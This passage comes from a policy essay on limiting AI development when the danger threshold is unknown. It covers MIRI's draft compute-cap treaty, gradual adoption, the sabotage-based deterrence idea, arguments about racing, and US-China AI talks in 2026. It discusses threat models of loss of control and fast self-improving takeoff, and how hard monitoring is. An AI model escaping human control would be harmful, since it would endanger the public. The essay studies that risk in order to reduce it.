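One way to set limits without knowing the threshold is to set them so far below it that its exact location hardly matters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, took this approach in a draft treaty published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored runs above 10^22. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to place it under monitoring. At typical efficiency, 16 of those chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for a banned training run.

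The treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of California's line of 10^26. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, so the treaty would forbid training a model that people have used for years without catastrophe. This seems to go against Liski and Salanié's result that a planner who has already reached a level safely should stay there, but a compute ceiling doesn't hold capability constant. With software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, a run of 10^24 operations would match today's run of 10^26 after two and a half years, so the hundredfold margin would last only that long unless software progress stopped as well.

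For this reason the draft would also restrict research into more efficient AI. That would make the treaty far more restrictive than a limit on large data centres. It would also be far harder to enforce, because inspectors can find a building full of chips but would struggle to detect a training idea sent by email. If some researchers carried on secretly despite a ban, governments might not notice how far the safe margin had shrunk.

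A low ceiling could give up enormous benefits. According to Bostrom, people die every day that medical advances are delayed, and a treaty that came to seem excessive might collapse and set off a race from the point where development had stopped. Supporters can reply that specialised AI for medicine doesn't require a giant general-purpose model, and that a civilisation can recover from a delay. The strength of this reply depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is just above today's capabilities. If the possible thresholds range from 100 to 200, stopping at 100 is clearly right. If the range began at 1,000, a ceiling of 100 would sacrifice most of the benefit without improving safety.

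A ceiling could also favour whoever is ahead. If companies could keep using the models they already had, newcomers could never catch up, and states without advanced AI would have to trust those with it. Lighter rules can have the same effect if large companies help to write them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, August 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy that they couldn't see a government rulebook for frontier models. In Polborn's model, having fewer developers doesn't make the world safer, so entrenching the leaders would be unfair without improving safety.

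### Adopting slowly while the harms show themselves

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman propose adopting a potentially dangerous technology slowly at first and faster later. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, their 2023 paper, models a technology that raises productivity growth wherever businesses adopt it but could prove disastrous. Wider use would make a disaster more damaging, and some sectors couldn't switch back to the old technology. Nobody knows at the outset whether the new technology is harmful, but each year without a disaster makes it less likely to be.

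For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology is harmful, and that if it is, its harm would be discovered at a constant rate of 20% a year. After five years with no sign of harm, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to 27%, and after ten years to 12%. The best policy therefore starts with a few uses and adds others at an increasing pace.

One surprising result is that it may be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. This can happen if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, because a disaster would then do more harm. Companies adopt the technology too quickly if they don't bear all the damage. A tax or rule that treats every sector alike helps but usually isn't enough, because some uses are more dangerous than others.

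On this reasoning, AI research might be one of the last uses of AI to allow, since a flaw that one model passes on to its successors is hard to undo. But competing companies value this use more than any other, and it is also the hardest for outsiders to see. The argument for waiting also assumes that harm appears fairly soon. If the threshold is hidden, years without visible harm would be much weaker evidence of safety.

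### Deterrence without a visible line

A national limit may not hold if a rival state is racing. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter each other from trying to dominate the world through AI by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence. A state would first spy on the project and covertly spoil its training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

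The proposal is appealing when the threshold is unknown because it gives states a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on fear of losing control of AI. Even a government that thought the threshold was far away or didn't exist would not want to lose its data centres.

But deterrence requires both sides to know which action will trigger the response. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI self-improvement begins inside companies that also build ordinary products. Suppose one large AI project in ten is a bid for superintelligence, and that some warning sign, such as a surge in computing, appears in 80% of bids and 20% of ordinary projects. Only 31% of the projects showing the sign would then be bids. A state that attacked all of them would mostly hit ordinary projects, and a company that wasn't pursuing superintelligence could still be attacked.

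Waiting for clearer evidence creates the opposite problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think a preventive attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. But Li and colleagues calculate that much of the time for a response may have passed before even an ideal monitor could be sure an explosion was under way.

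Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that states would carry out the threat. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But the threat could fail to deter a rival and still lead to war. Rendall and colleagues warn that states might accept the risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

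States could instead agree to limit something that satellites and inspectors can see, such as the size of a data centre, and set the limit well below any level likely to be dangerous. That would make the threat clearer, but it would have the same weaknesses as a compute limit.

### The case for racing, and the trap in it

Advocates of racing argue that someone will build superintelligence anyway, and that the United States and its allies would use it better than an authoritarian rival. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI first. A large lead could also help with safety, because the leader could stop near a suspected threshold and still be ahead. If a rival won't stop, a state that stops may lose the race without making anyone safer, as in Conitzer's duplex.

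Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that the first state to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They argue that racing is then self-defeating. A rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it succeeded. The racing state could escape this danger only if its rival

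* didn't understand what was at stake, in which case there would be no race to win;
* couldn't tell how far the project had got, which is unlikely for something so large;
* or expected to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

Good security wouldn't solve this, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the research has more reason to attack.

If advanced AI would give whoever builds it a decisive advantage, loss of control is also more likely. Rivals would have time to respond if capability rose gradually, so a decisive lead probably requires a very fast takeoff, which is when control would be hardest. Katzke and Futerman add that the few people in charge of such a system could dominate their own country too, which would defeat the purpose of a race to protect democracy.

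They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", a kind of coordination game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table reverses these last two payoffs, contradicting their description.) A state does better by holding back if it believes there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be above one half. So states can have good reason to hold back even when verification is quite poor, if racing is bad enough for both sides.

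The conclusion depends heavily on those payoffs, and Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case where racing is the better choice. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it develops superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop it, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would then go ahead. An agreement that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision, so in practice the choice depends on how well states can check on each other.

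Katzke and Futerman are too optimistic when it comes to self-improving AI. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, mainly because of its enormous data centres. But in 2026 the companies automating AI research sell versions of the same models to customers and train them on the same kinds of chips. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

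The case for racing rests on a weak premise of its own, that the rival is racing for superintelligence too. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is doing so yet. If they are right, an American race could create the rival it is meant to beat. But restraint without verification is dangerous if China is already racing, since the United States may not find out in time. The United States therefore has reason to learn more about what China is doing, and talks are one way to do that.

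### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

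Even an alert channel needs a policy threshold. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which ones to share with each other. One likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. This is easier to define than dangerous self-improvement because it has a victim who can report it. A takeoff inside a company might produce no incident until it was far advanced.

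US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to go further at the November meeting in Shenzhen and share good practice for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). That could matter more than the alerts, since rivals who test in the same way are more likely to agree on what they find. But testing before release would still miss a model that a company used only for its own research.

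On 19 November Xi called for China and the United States to cooperate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. Both sides can follow that rule without knowing where self-improvement becomes dangerous, but each would find it hard to check whether the other was following it.

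Neither the United States nor China has announced a capability level at which both would stop. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The restrictions might widen the gap between the two countries, which in some models of rivalry reduces the pressure to cut safety. But they also give China a reason to make its own chips, which would make any future limit on computing power harder for the United States to verify.
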